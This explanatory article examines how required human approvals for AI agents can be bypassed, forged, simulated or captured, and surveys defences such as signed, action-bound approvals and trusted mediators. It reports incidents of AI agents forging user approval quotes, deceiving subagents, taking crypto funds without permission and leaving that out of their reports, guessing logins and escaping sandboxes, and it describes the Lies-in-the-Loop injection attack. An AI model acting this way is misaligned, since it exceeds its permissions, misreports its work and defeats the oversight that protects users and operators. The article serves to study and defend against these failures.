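# Spoofing, simulating and capturing the human input an AI system requires

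## What a required human input is supposed to guarantee

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot act, or cannot earn the reward that shapes their behaviour, until a person supplies an input such as a click, a signature, a rating or a typed "yes". Engineers usually call this arrangement a human in the loop. It is meant to put a person's judgment between the system and any harm it might do. But software can only check for the input, not the judgment behind it, so the input can arrive without that judgment. Something other than the person may forge the input (spoofing), a model of the person may supply a predicted answer (simulation), or the person may answer while the AI system controls what the answer will be (capture).

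An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or moving money, to carry out a task. Developers train an agent by repeatedly adjusting it to behave in ways that earn more reward, a number that scores how well it did. They then deploy it, which means people start using it for real work. Human input can be required in either phase. For example, a person's rating may set the reward during training, and a person may have to approve an action before a deployed agent can take it.

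### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage bill. The agent finds a large database that no program seems to have touched for months, and it prepares a command to delete it. The company's rules require a manager to approve any deletion first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise puts deletion among the irreversible or high-stakes actions that need explicit approval beforehand, though it lets an agent run searches without asking and edit files as long as it notifies the user.

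Six links connect the command to the deletion:

1. The action: the agent proposes one exact command, aimed at one named database.
2. The display: the manager sees a request on her screen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends that it show what the agent will do, the agent's reasoning, what will change and how to undo it.
3. The judgment: the manager works out whether the company can do without the database. She may remember that the accountants open it once a year.
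4. The click: she presses "approve" or "reject".
5. The signal: software records her click.
6. The gate: a mechanism checks for the signal and, if it finds a yes, lets the command run.

The manager is the approver, the person whose input the rule requires. Real gates work similarly. In the toolkit that OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide documents, a call that needs approval pauses the agent's run, the pending call goes out for a decision, and the run later resumes where it stopped.

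Products differ in what a "yes" refers to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems with approval prompts and found that most ask about each command or call. Some tie the approval to the tool rather than the specific command, and at least one research system groups several related actions into one decision. So the manager may be agreeing to delete this database or to let the system use the deletion tool, and the recorded "yes" can look the same.

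### The argument for the gate, and where it breaks

The safety case is a short deduction.

1. The system cannot act without the signal.
2. Only a person's judgment produces the signal.
3. That judgment rejects harmful actions.

So the gate stops harmful actions.

If losing the database would hurt the company, the manager rejects the request, no approval reaches the gate, and the command never runs. This reasoning is valid, but it shows only that the gate blocks the harmful command, which a gate that never opened would also do. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires two properties of an approval protocol. Completeness means that an honest person's approval gets through. Approval-binding means that no adversary can get the protocol to accept an approval the person did not grant.

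The deduction also treats each action separately. A manager might approve a backup and then a deletion, which is sensible in that order, but running the deletion first destroys the data. Breckenridge and colleagues mention this kind of reordering and leave it to the application to prevent.

The four ways for the argument to fail look like this in the database case:

| Failure | Premise it denies | Where the chain breaks | The deletion |
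|---|---|---|---|
| Going round the gate | 1 | The gate | The agent deletes the database by a route that has no gate on it |
| Spoofing | 2 | The click or the signal | The record shows an approval, but nobody decided anything |
| Simulation | 2 | The judgment | A model of the manager predicts "yes", and the gate accepts the prediction |
| Capture | 3 | The display or the judgment | The request describes the database as an empty test copy, and the manager approves |

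The simplest of these failures is bypassing the gate. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but such instructions can't block a command from running. In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a firm that makes software for rental businesses, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds. According to The Indian Express, in *'No warning, no confirmation'*, no confirmation prompt appeared, and the firm's founder concluded that system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) are "advisory, not enforcing". The hosting company later told Live Science, for *'I violated every principle I was given'*, that it had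 restored the data. Neither agent needed to fake an approval. A gate that covered every route to the action would prevent this failure, but not the other three.

Some designs give up premise 1 on purpose. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between approval before execution, review afterwards, and escalation, where the agent runs freely and halts only when a risk signal appears. Review afterwards saves the database only if somebody can still undo the deletion. Escalation depends on its trigger. If the trigger is the agent's own low confidence, the agent won't halt when it is confident but wrong.

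Spoofing means producing or claiming the signal when no person made the decision it reports. Simulation means using a model's prediction of a person's answer in place of the answer itself. Both violate the requirement that only a person's judgment produce the signal, yet in both the gate works as designed, because it checks for a "yes" and finds one. A spoofed approval may have no basis at all, while a simulated one is based on an estimate of what a manager, for example, would have said. That estimate may well be correct, though whether a correct estimate is good enough is a separate question. A single event can be both, as when a model predicts the manager's answer and the log then reads "approved by manager" although she never made the decision.

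Capture means leaving the person in place while controlling what they see, believe, want or dare to answer. The click is genuine, and so is the decision behind it, but the decision no longer screens out harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a useful account of what premise 3 takes for granted. Someone overseeing a system can reliably reduce risk, they argue, only with four things:

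- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help;
- self-control, the ability to choose a course and follow through with it;
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Causal power is premise 1 from the manager's point of view, since a "reject" button that has no effect can't stop anything. Capture targets the other three conditions. A false description of the database takes away her epistemic access. A bribe, or a long campaign of persuasion, changes her intentions. A threat removes her self-control because, according to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), another agent is then steering her actions.

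Premise 3 can also fail without the AI system causing it. The manager may forget about the accountants, for example. That is an ordinary mistake rather than capture, and the distinction matters for the remedy. Training the manager better helps against mistakes but may not help much against a system that chooses what she sees.

Approval-binding shows the limits of a technical guarantee. In the formal model of Breckenridge and colleagues, a single bit represents the human's yes or no to each request, and the definition lets the adversary set it. The protocol must still ensure that it accepts only messages the human saw and approved. A protocol can therefore fully meet the definition while an attacker dictates every answer. Breckenridge and colleagues state that they do not consider whether the person engages with requests or rubber-stamps them. Their guarantee establishes most of premise 2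 (a person was shown this exact action and approved it) but adds no support for premise 3.

### Three hard cases

Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, a guide to another agent toolkit, describes a mode in which a person can grant a standing permission by answering "trust". The answer approves the current call, and later calls to the same tool skip the prompt for the rest of the session. If the manager answers "trust" in the morning, when the agent asks to delete an old log file, the same tool could delete the database that afternoon without asking her. She decided that the tool may run, and the gate applied that decision, but she did not judge whether the database should be deleted. Recording the deletion as "allowed under this morning's permission" would be accurate, but recording it as "approved by the manager" would be false and would meet the definition of spoofing.

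*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests considering whether a type of action that users always approve should move to the tier that needs no approval. If the manager makes that change, she is granting another standing permission. But if the software makes it based on her past answers, it is predicting her approval, which is simulation, however crude the model.

American law has dealt with something close to the case of an assistant who clicks for the manager. In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the President may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces it. The Office stressed that it was not suggesting he may delegate the decision to approve the bill. It traced the rule to old English cases, including one from 1701 in which the court held that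 a man could authorise another to endorse a bill of exchange in his name.

The same distinction applies to the assistant's click. If the manager has read the request and told him to go ahead, the approval is valid because it records her decision. If he clicks because he knows what she would say, he is simulating her decision, using his own idea of her in place of the model. If he clicks based on his own view, a person has judged the deletion, but the signal wrongly identifies that person as the manager. This is spoofing unless the company has also made him an approver.

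A manager could also hand her credentials to the agent and let it approve its own requests. She would have consented to the arrangement, but she would not have decided on each action herself. Breckenridge and colleagues treat this as a serious threat, since people may do it out of laziness or to blame the agent later, and they call a protocol "strong" if it withstands it.

A reviewer who never reads is harder to classify, because the right person clicks and an identity check will detect nothing. But premise 2 still fails, because the click didn't come from any judgment about the deletion. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing. The official guidelines, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement". Under those guidelines,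 someone who routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The AEPD also considers whether the reviewer has enough time. Someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day has to get through about 21 pages a minute.

Taken literally, the definition of spoofing covers a manager who clicks approve without reading the request, and makes her the spoofer. It seems more useful to keep the word for signals that the approver did not give, and to treat inattention as a fault of the approver or of her working conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval gate may get a click without scrutiny, and its author admits to running an approval queue that failed an audit for effective human control. The case becomes capture if the agent buries the deletion among hundreds of trivial requests so that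 the manager stops reading, because the agent then controls what she sees.

### Two senses of "indispensable"

People who want to make humans indispensable to AI may mean either of two things. The system may need a person's input in order to act, like the agent with the database, or it may need people in order to keep existing or running, because they supply its power, build its chips or repair it when it breaks. Samuel Butler expressed hope about the second kind of dependence in 1863, when he wrote that machines would probably treat us kindly because their existence depended on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) takes that line as its starting point. A recent post by Tomasz Hreczuch, submitted to the forum LessWrong, gives a modern version in which an advanced AI might run perfectly well without humans but still need them to restart it after a catastrophe.

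An AI system can need people to keep it running without needing their approval to act, or the reverse. An agent whose servers would fail in a week without human technicians can still delete a database if deletion doesn't require approval. Another agent that can't delete anything until a person clicks to approve it may need nobody to keep it running.

Gates and dependence also protect people in different ways. A gate blocks an action whatever the agent's goals are. Dependence is supposed to make treating people well advantageous to AI systems, but recent models suggest that it does so only under certain conditions. In Lo and Zhao's model, some AI systems use some of their resources to serve people, and people can restore systems after a shared failure. Natural selection among the systems favours this service only if people direct their help accurately enough to the systems that provide it,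 and only while the systems cannot restore themselves too easily. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no service at all, even among systems that cannot restore themselves.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gets a similar answer from bargaining theory. Humans and an AI that cares nothing for them divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans receive at least a share *x̄*, enough to sustain their labour and institutions; otherwise it works at a fraction *θ* of full productivity. Humans need a share *x*ₕ to be as well off as they were before AI. A division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists exactly when

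*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

The left-hand side is what the AI gets by working without humans and keeping everything it produces. The right-hand side is what it has left, at full productivity, after giving humans the larger of the two shares. If that share is 30 per cent, the bargain disappears once the AI can manage 70 per cent of its productivity alone. The condition depends on the AI's independence, not its raw capability. Mohseni therefore concludes that being needed gives people leverage but cannot replace alignment, meaning an AI that itself gives weight to how people fare.

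Forum proposals often confuse the two senses. A typical one starts from a system that cannot score its own performance without human evaluators, and concludes that such a system would always have to avoid harming humanity. But the system as described needs the scores, which don't depend on humanity's survival. A single compliant evaluator could keep supplying them, and so could a forgery or a good enough model of the evaluator.

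## Forged, assumed and overstated approval

A recorded approval means that a particular person decided in favour of a particular action, so whether it is spoofed depends on what that person decided, not on how the record looks. A misspelt "ok" is a good approval if a manager typed it about the action in question, but a flawless digital signature is spoofed if software applied it while she was asleep.

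Spoofing comes in three grades, which differ in how much of a real decision lies underneath:

- A forged signal has no decision under it at all. The agent tells the gate "the manager said yes" when she has said nothing.
- An assumed permission rests on the system's own belief that the person would not mind. The agent sees that no program has touched the database for months, concludes that the manager won't object, and enters an approval.
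- An overstated permission starts from a real but narrower approval. The manager agreed to delete old log files, and the agent reports that she approved "the cleanup", database included.

Assuming permission is like simulation at first, but it becomes spoofing when the agent claims that permission was given. If the agent logs "manager not asked, agent expects she would agree", readers know that the manager hasn't decided and can object. If it logs "approved", they have no reason to object because they believe she has already agreed.

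### Does the agent have to mean to deceive?

An approval gate is there to make sure that a person decided. It fails whether the agent lied, misread an instruction or made something up by accident, and the manager loses the database in each case. Criminal law usually requires intent to defraud for forgery, and the word "spoofing" suggests something similar, but criminal law has a different purpose, which is to assign blame.

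Leaving intent out of the definition is also practical, because nobody can reliably infer it from a model's behaviour. If the definition required intent, an invented approval would not count as spoofing until someone had established what the model intended, and most real cases would go unclassified.

This category includes both honest misreadings and fabrications, which call for different responses. Clearer requests should help with an agent that misreads, while an agent that deceives may just look for the next weak point. Intent is therefore worth investigating after a spoofed approval is found, but the approval can be called spoofed before the intent is known. The recorded cases support this, including some in the grade where intent seems most necessary to the classification.

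### Forged signals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, monitors how they behave in internal use. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released under two sets of safeguards) describes a clear case of forged approval that the monitoring caught. A destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 passed the check with a quotation that the user had never written: "Bypass limit for deletes please. Make sure we are deleting right things". The deletion would free computing power that an experiment needed.

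Anthropic adds that the model had mentioned deleting the job before it received "the user's approval message", so the user apparently approved something. If that message covered the deletion, the model invented evidence of a real approval; if it covered less, the model also overstated what the user had approved. Either way, the invented sentence would have passed the check even if the user had sent no message.

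The same monitoring found a forged signal with no apparent motive. Someone had asked Fable 5.1 to track how many alerts in a row had gone by without a human response. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic classes this as somewhat harmless but erratic behaviour, and it was probably a hallucination, meaning that the model generated false content without any plan behind it. Even without intent to deceive, the invented reply defeated the purpose of such a counter, which is to show when nobody is watching.

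A login page admits anyone who has the password, on the assumption that they also have permission. During training, some of Anthropic's tasks presented the model with a login screen but no password, and rewarded it for guessing its way in. Anthropic then built a separate test from environments without this fault, to see whether the habit carried over. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess login details in 100 per cent of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious workarounds in about 20 per cent. These figures cover only tasks in which a login screen stood between the model and its goal, not ordinary work. They do show how a system can learn to forge approval, because the training rewarded getting past the screen whether or not anyone had given permission. Anthropic later found that around half of its computer-use environments either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible,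 and it withdrew those environments until it could improve them.

### Assumed permission

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. Its task included deploying contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) to Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Deployment requires a fee in test currency, which has no value outside testing. According to the incident report quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had not provided a funded wallet or allowed the model to spend from accounts it found on its own.

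Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* recounts that the model first tried and failed to obtain free test currency. It then looked for accounts whose recovery phrases, the strings of words that give access to an account, were publicly known. It checked 362 addresses and found one that held enough. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning about whether using the money was ethical. The model concluded that such funds were "effectively abandoned" and worthless, and went ahead. Its final report didn't mention where the money came from or that it had spent it. OpenAI found out three months later, on 25 September, while reviewing the activity of older models.

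In the report that Engadget quotes, OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its own view of the probable harm for the holder's consent. This is worse than a bad prediction of the holder's answer. The quoted reasoning goes straight from "worthless" and "abandoned" to "fine" without estimating what the holder would say. That is a judgment about harm, and a person may refuse a harmless request for reasons of their own. The judgment was also shaky, because the model had just failed to get test currency for free and so had good evidence that the currency was worth something to anyone with a contract to deploy.

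The assumption also produced a signal of consent. An Ethereum network carries out a payment only if it is signed with the account's key, and it treats that signature as the holder's consent. The signature here was valid, and no software on the network could have told it apart from one the holder had made.

The model lacked permission from both the account holder and OpenAI. In its defence, anyone who leaves currency in an account with a published key can hardly expect it to stay there, and people on a test network might well treat such accounts as shared. But this is an argument that the holder had given everyone standing permission to take the funds, which the model did not establish. Even if it had, OpenAI had not given it permission to spend other people's funds.

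An AI system can assume permission without intending to deceive, since it may sincerely believe that nobody would mind. In this case, the system's failure to report the payment is more troubling than the payment itself. The system may have wanted to hide the payment, or it may habitually report only results, and the published reasoning does not show which. If the final report had been truthful, OpenAI would have learned of the payment in June instead of September.

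### Overstated permission

Anthropic's monitoring also caught a case in which a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a review of a proposed code change. Fable 5.1 gave the job to a subagent, an agent started by another agent to do part of its work. The subagent refused to act without a direct order from the user. In its reasoning, Fable 5.1 noted that the subagent had refused because "a peer's message isn't consent", and that a new session might treat the instruction as the user's own if it came as the opening prompt. So it started a new subagent with a message that claimed to come from the user by name. The message falsely said that the user had written the review and its six comments, and it told the subagent not to ask for confirmation again. Anthropic reports that auto mode, in which an automatic classifier vets actions, blocked the command.

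The user did decide that something should be posted, but had not claimed to be the author or waived further questions. Of these cases, this one comes closest to deliberate deception, because the model had worked out how the recipient would probably take the message. The permission would be overstated even without the deception, since an agent that honestly took "post" to mean all of this would have put the same review under the same person's name.

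Deciding how far a permission reaches is harder. Every instruction needs some interpretation. A manager who says "delete the old logs" has also agreed that the agent may open the folder they are in, although she never said so. Agents can also be too cautious, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, includes advice for when they ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Going beyond the literal words therefore isn't enough to make a permission overstated. A better test is whether the person meant her approval to cover the action. Applying it requires the agent to think about what is in her mind, but the agent is interpreting a decision she has already made, whereas in simulation it would be making the decision for her.

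Sometimes people don't fully convey to an agent what they have approved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran security tests in which agents had permission to attack only a set of simulated networks. During the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet, and the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. The institute deserves some blame for being vague about the internet, but permission to attack a simulated network can't sensibly be read as permission to use a third party's token. As with the wallet, the model treated a credential it was able to use as one it was allowed to use. In October 2026 OpenAI described further cases in which agents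 took routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring of them.

### How a claim of approval hardens between agents

Many systems now divide a task among several agents, which report to each other in short written messages. A claim of approval can grow on the way without any of them inventing anything. In the database example it might go like this:

1. The manager writes: "Clear out any storage we don't use."
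2. The first agent notes: "Manager wants unused storage cleared. The customer database looks unused. Not confirmed with her."
3. A second agent summarises this for a third: "Manager wants unused storage cleared, including the customer database."
4. The third agent tells the gate: "Deletion of customer database approved by manager."

The crucial information is lost at the third step. Summaries are meant to be short, and "not confirmed with her" is easy to cut because it describes the evidence rather than the job the next agent has to do. Without that caveat, the third agent has no reason to doubt the claim. It sees a plain statement about what the manager wants, and can easily turn "wants" into "approved".

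The warning can be lost at any handover, but restoring it requires someone to go back to the manager or her original message. Suppose each handover has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the warning. It then survives five handovers 59 per cent of the time, and ten only 35 per cent. Repetition makes the problem worse, because if two agents both report that the manager approved, a third may take this as confirmation, even though both relied on the same unverified note.

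Refusals can disappear in the same way. The subagent that would not post the review had handled the claim correctly, but its replacement had no record of the refusal. Suppose that each new subagent has a one in five chance of accepting an unverified claim, independently of the others. An agent that can start up to five of them then has about a 67 per cent chance of finding one that accepts. A cautious subagent is therefore weak protection unless its refusal is passed on to its replacement.

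Anthropic has some evidence that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5, and about as likely as Mythos 5, to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Anthropic also suspects that Fable 5.1 may be slightly more prone to distort the user's intent when it instructs subagents, though it says changes to its own safeguards and subagent instructions could explain the difference. It acknowledges that its automated tests have relatively thin coverage of scenarios with several agents and of very long tasks. Claims of approval have the most opportunity to become overstated in those settings.

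As a partial remedy, agents can pass on the person's exact words with a pointer to the original message, which is stored where agents can read it but not change it. A simple lookup would then have shown that the sentence about bypassing the limit for deletes was invented. Technical methods can go further and tie an approval to one person and one action.

### How often it happens, and to what end

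Anthropic found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (a completion is a single output of the model). That figure covers much more than spoofed approvals, and the share that involved spoofing is unknown. It includes cases in which no approval was forged, such as a command reworded to get past a malfunctioning security check, and a workaround that a near-final version of the model wrote for future outages of the classifier that vets its actions.

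However, a long task can involve many completions, so the share of tasks affected could be much higher. At the ceiling of one in 10,000, a company that ran a million completions a day would have 100 such events daily. The rate also includes only the events that the monitoring recognised.

Anthropic also directly measures models' willingness to bypass approval. In its automated audit, other models run about 4,100 investigations of the tested model, whose behaviour is scored on a scale that goes up to 10. One measure, "approval-gate bypass", covers taking an action that needs human approval without receiving it. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The measure doesn't distinguish between faking an approval and ignoring the gate, so it can't show which of the two changed.

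In nearly all of these cases the model was trying to finish somebody's task, and the cases do not show a settled aim of escaping oversight. The deletion would have freed computing power for an experiment, the user did want a review posted, and the wallet agent took currency to deploy contracts it had permission to deploy. The monitoring found no long-running strategic deception or evasion of oversight. Anthropic also points out that Mythos 5.1 was slightly less inclined than Opus 5 to explore the limits of its permissions when no task called for it, and calls this weak evidence that the model is overeager. That seems about right, since a system that wanted more control for its own sake would presumably explore those limits more.

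A monitor finding nothing is weak evidence partly because the model is among the most capable that Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. The same result would be more reassuring for a model less skilled at these things.

Newer models appear to respect boundaries better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This is a large drop in the kind of conduct seen in the wallet case, but the test did not measure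 false claims of approval. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Overeagerness is a less alarming explanation than a hidden plan, but it is little reassurance about approval gates. An overeager agent has a reason to fake an approval only when a gate keeps it from finishing a task, and those gates cover actions that somebody decided a person had to approve.

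## Tying an approval to a person and to an action

If an agent can open a gate by writing "approved by manager", it can do so without the manager's approval, either by mistake or by deception. The usual remedy is to require evidence that the agent can't produce by itself. Under the strict rule in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026), a field that merely asserts that a human approved is not evidence, and missing evidence never counts as consent.

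For the deletion of the company's database, sound evidence would have to establish six things:

1. A person took part, not just a program.
2. That person was the manager.
3. Her screen showed a particular description of the deletion.
4. She agreed to it, and did not merely open the request.
5. The command that runs is the one she agreed to.
6. Her agreement is recent, and nobody has used it before.

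A system can easily prove one part of an approval, such as whose face was shown, and assume the rest. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, imagines a system that matches an employee's face against a stored template and then labels a file transfer "human-approved". The match doesn't show that a living person was in front of the camera, let alone that the employee wanted to send this file to this recipient. A phone camera can capture a face during ordinary use, so the American standards body NIST requires a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, before such a match counts as evidence of even an intention to log in.

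Knowing who gave an approval doesn't establish what they approved either. Tsipursky's *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock* gives the example of an employee who verifies her identity and approves a purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the shipping address. Her identity is still certain, but she never approved the revised order.

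### Signatures, challenges and passkeys

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers. The manager's phone generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to the gate. To sign a message, the phone reduces it to a digest, a short string that changes if even one character of the message changes. Nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same digest. The phone then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The gate can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message, but not to make a new signature.

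A copied signature is as valid as the original, so an agent that kept Monday's approval could present it again on Tuesday. The standard defence is a one-time challenge. The gate sends a fresh random number, the phone signs it along with the message, and the gate rejects any signature that covers an old number.

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, is the standard behind passkeys and uses both ideas for logging in to websites. The private key is held in an authenticator, such as a phone or a USB security key, which can run two checks before it signs. The test of user presence requires only an interaction, typically a touch, from anyone. User verification requires something like a PIN or a fingerprint, to tell users apart. It is only limited evidence of identity, because several people may know the PIN or have their fingerprints registered on the same device.

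W3C defines user consent as agreeing to a request, which includes reading and understanding the prompt, and it makes authenticators responsible for ensuring that nothing happens without consent. Neither the user presence check nor the user verification check can ensure this, because a manager who enters her PIN just to dismiss the prompt passes both.

The key's location also matters. W3C allows an authenticator to be ordinary software on a general-purpose computer, and an agent that controls the computer may be able to operate the authenticator too. But software can't touch a security key on the manager's desk. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the face-verification company iProov, therefore seems too sweeping when he says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that with just a passkey there is no way of knowing whether the human or the agent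 authorised something.

A more basic problem with using WebAuthn to approve a deletion is that it was designed for logins. *PSEA Token Profile* (Yossif, 2026) explains that an authenticator signs a fixed structure and can't sign an arbitrary action. WebAuthn once had two extensions for confirming transactions, but Level 2 of the standard removed both. A service can still compute the challenge partly from the action, so that the signature covers the action indirectly, but the manager would typically see a login prompt, not a description of the database.

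### What you see is what you sign

A person can't read the data that a key signs. The signer sees only one possible representation of the bits, as *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues) points out. A dishonest program can display one payment and submit another for signature. "What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is the requirement that what is displayed matches what is signed. Better cryptography can't guarantee this, because a signature's security also depends on the integrity of the computer that runs the signing program, as *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh) argues.

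The established solution is a trusted path, a channel between the person and a trusted component. Other software can't change what the channel displays or respond in the person's place. A cryptocurrency hardware wallet, for example, shows the payment on its own small screen, so malware on the owner's laptop can't change what she sees there. European payment law has a related rule for remote electronic payments. The payer must know the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either invalidates the code.

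An approval therefore needs two links, one from the screen to the signature and another from the signature to the action. Yossif's proposed token secures only the link to the action and leaves the display out of scope. If the screen were compromised, the manager could think she was approving the deletion of an old log file while her key signed the deletion of the database.

### Consent Integrity

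An AI agent often writes the text of the approval request that should restrain it. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) starts from an attack that researchers at the security firm Checkmarx described in 2025 as "Lies-in-the-Loop". An attacker takes control of the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a document, and the agent asks for approval of a harmless action while it prepares a different one. It may write a false summary, bury the dangerous part under filler, encode it so that nobody can read it, or swap the action after the user approves it. The vendors who received the report classed the attack as outside the threats they defend against.

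An agent's summary can be unreliable even when there is no attacker, as when Fable 5.1 told a subagent that a user had written a review. Weng therefore wants the approval text to come from a trusted mediator, a program that sits between the agent and the computer and reads the action itself. The text should include every fact that matters for security and reach the person over a trusted path, and the resulting approval should allow only that action to run. Weng calls this combination Consent Integrity.

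The mediator intercepts each command, file change and network request before it takes effect. Its analyzer strips padding and undoes layers of encoding to find the underlying command. If the command runs a script, the analyzer reads the script too. It also tracks where files came from, so running a downloaded file counts as running code from the internet. It then looks for these dangers: network connections, downloaded code, access to passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, extra privileges, and changes outside the agent's workspace.

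If the analyzer finds a danger, the mediator asks the person for approval and writes the prompt from the analyzer's findings. The mediator shows the agent's own account only if it is labeled as untrusted. In Weng's example, the agent asks to "apply the recommended editor settings", and the mediator tells the person that the action would run code from a named website. Actions the analyzer can clear go ahead without a prompt.

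When the person approves an action, the mediator binds the approval to the digest of that action. It computes the digest again before execution and refuses the action if the two digests differ, so an agent can't get approval for one command and then run another.

The analyzer can't inspect every action. It may be unable to read a compiled program, for instance. In that case the mediator must label the action "uninspectable" and ask for approval instead of presenting it as safe. Weng wants to eliminate the silent approval bypass, in which a dangerous action runs even though the mediator neither warned of the danger nor labeled the action uninspectable.

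This is why the guarantee is only relative to the analyzer. The mediator reports whatever its analyzer can reliably extract and flags the rest, but the person may still not learn what the action does. A mediator whose analyzer extracted nothing would satisfy the definition by flagging everything, but it would not help the manager.

Weng built a prototype of the analyzer, the text and the binding in about 500 lines of Python. Weng assumed the other two parts, the trusted path and the interception of every action, were in place. The prototype blocked all three attempts to swap an action after approval. It also explained or flagged all 22 malicious test cases, while a baseline that relied on the agent's summaries approved every one. But Weng wrote these cases alongside the analyzer and warns against relying on the perfect score.

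A better test uses two public catalogues compiled by other people. GTFOBins lists ways to abuse ordinary programs, and tldr-pages gives examples of their normal use.

| Result | Abuses (1,330 commands) | Normal use (28,798 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | about 9% |
| Prompt saying "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype prompted on 90 per cent of the abuses, but it prompted even more often on normal commands, so a prompt by itself was no sign of danger. Only the prompts that named a danger were more common for abuses. The comparison is rough, because the two catalogues cover different mixes of programs. The rate for normal use is probably also higher than a working programmer would see, since tldr-pages has entries for thousands of programs that most people rarely run.

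Both kinds of error come from the same list of trusted programs. The analyzer marked 83.4 per cent of the normal commands uninspectable only because the program wasn't on the list, and every abuse it missed used a program on the list. A longer list therefore means fewer prompts but more missed abuses. Of the 133 misses, 85 were minor writes to temporary folders and 8 were harmless steps such as creating a directory. Weng counts 21 as real abuses that the analyzer can't detect, such as ways of breaking out of a text editor.

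Improvements to the analyzer, including a check for writes outside the workspace, had already cut the misses from 15 to 10 per cent. Weng compares this work to a treadmill and doubts that a mediator can avoid the trade-off if it only inspects commands from outside.

Even a perfect analyzer would omit some of what the manager needs to know. It could show that a command permanently destroys a named database, but not that the accountants open that database once a year, because that information isn't in the command.

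### The Human Approval and Presence Specification

On 17 September 2026, iProov published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), a set of rules for checking that a person approved a specific action before an agent carries it out. The company describes it as experimental. It has an open-source licence and comes with test data and a partial reference implementation.

The procedure has four steps: pause the action, show the person exactly what the agent wants to do, obtain proof that the person is present and approves, and verify the proof before letting the action proceed. Organisations decide which actions need this and how strong the proof must be. HAPS doesn't require a face scan or any other particular method.

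Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes HAPS as binding a provider's assertion of presence and approval to a machine-readable action. The recipient can check that the evidence belongs to that action, but has to trust the provider's assertion that a person was present.

On 22 October iProov launched the first service to implement HAPS. When a company's policy requires approval, the service shows the named approver the exact action and its scope, checks that person's face, and issues a signed, single-use credential. If the amount or destination of a payment changes afterwards, the credential no longer matches and the payment stays blocked.

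The security of iProov's face check depends on how well it detects fakes, and that could change as the fakes improve. Andrew Bud, the company's chief executive, says that "agents will never have faces", but software can generate convincing images of faces, and iProov itself advertises its resistance to deepfakes.

HAPS is still an experimental proposal from one company, iProov, which has been inviting others to adopt it. NIST officials are also still working out baseline requirements, including how to tell agents and people apart. NIST's February concept paper on the identity of agents drew around 650 responses.

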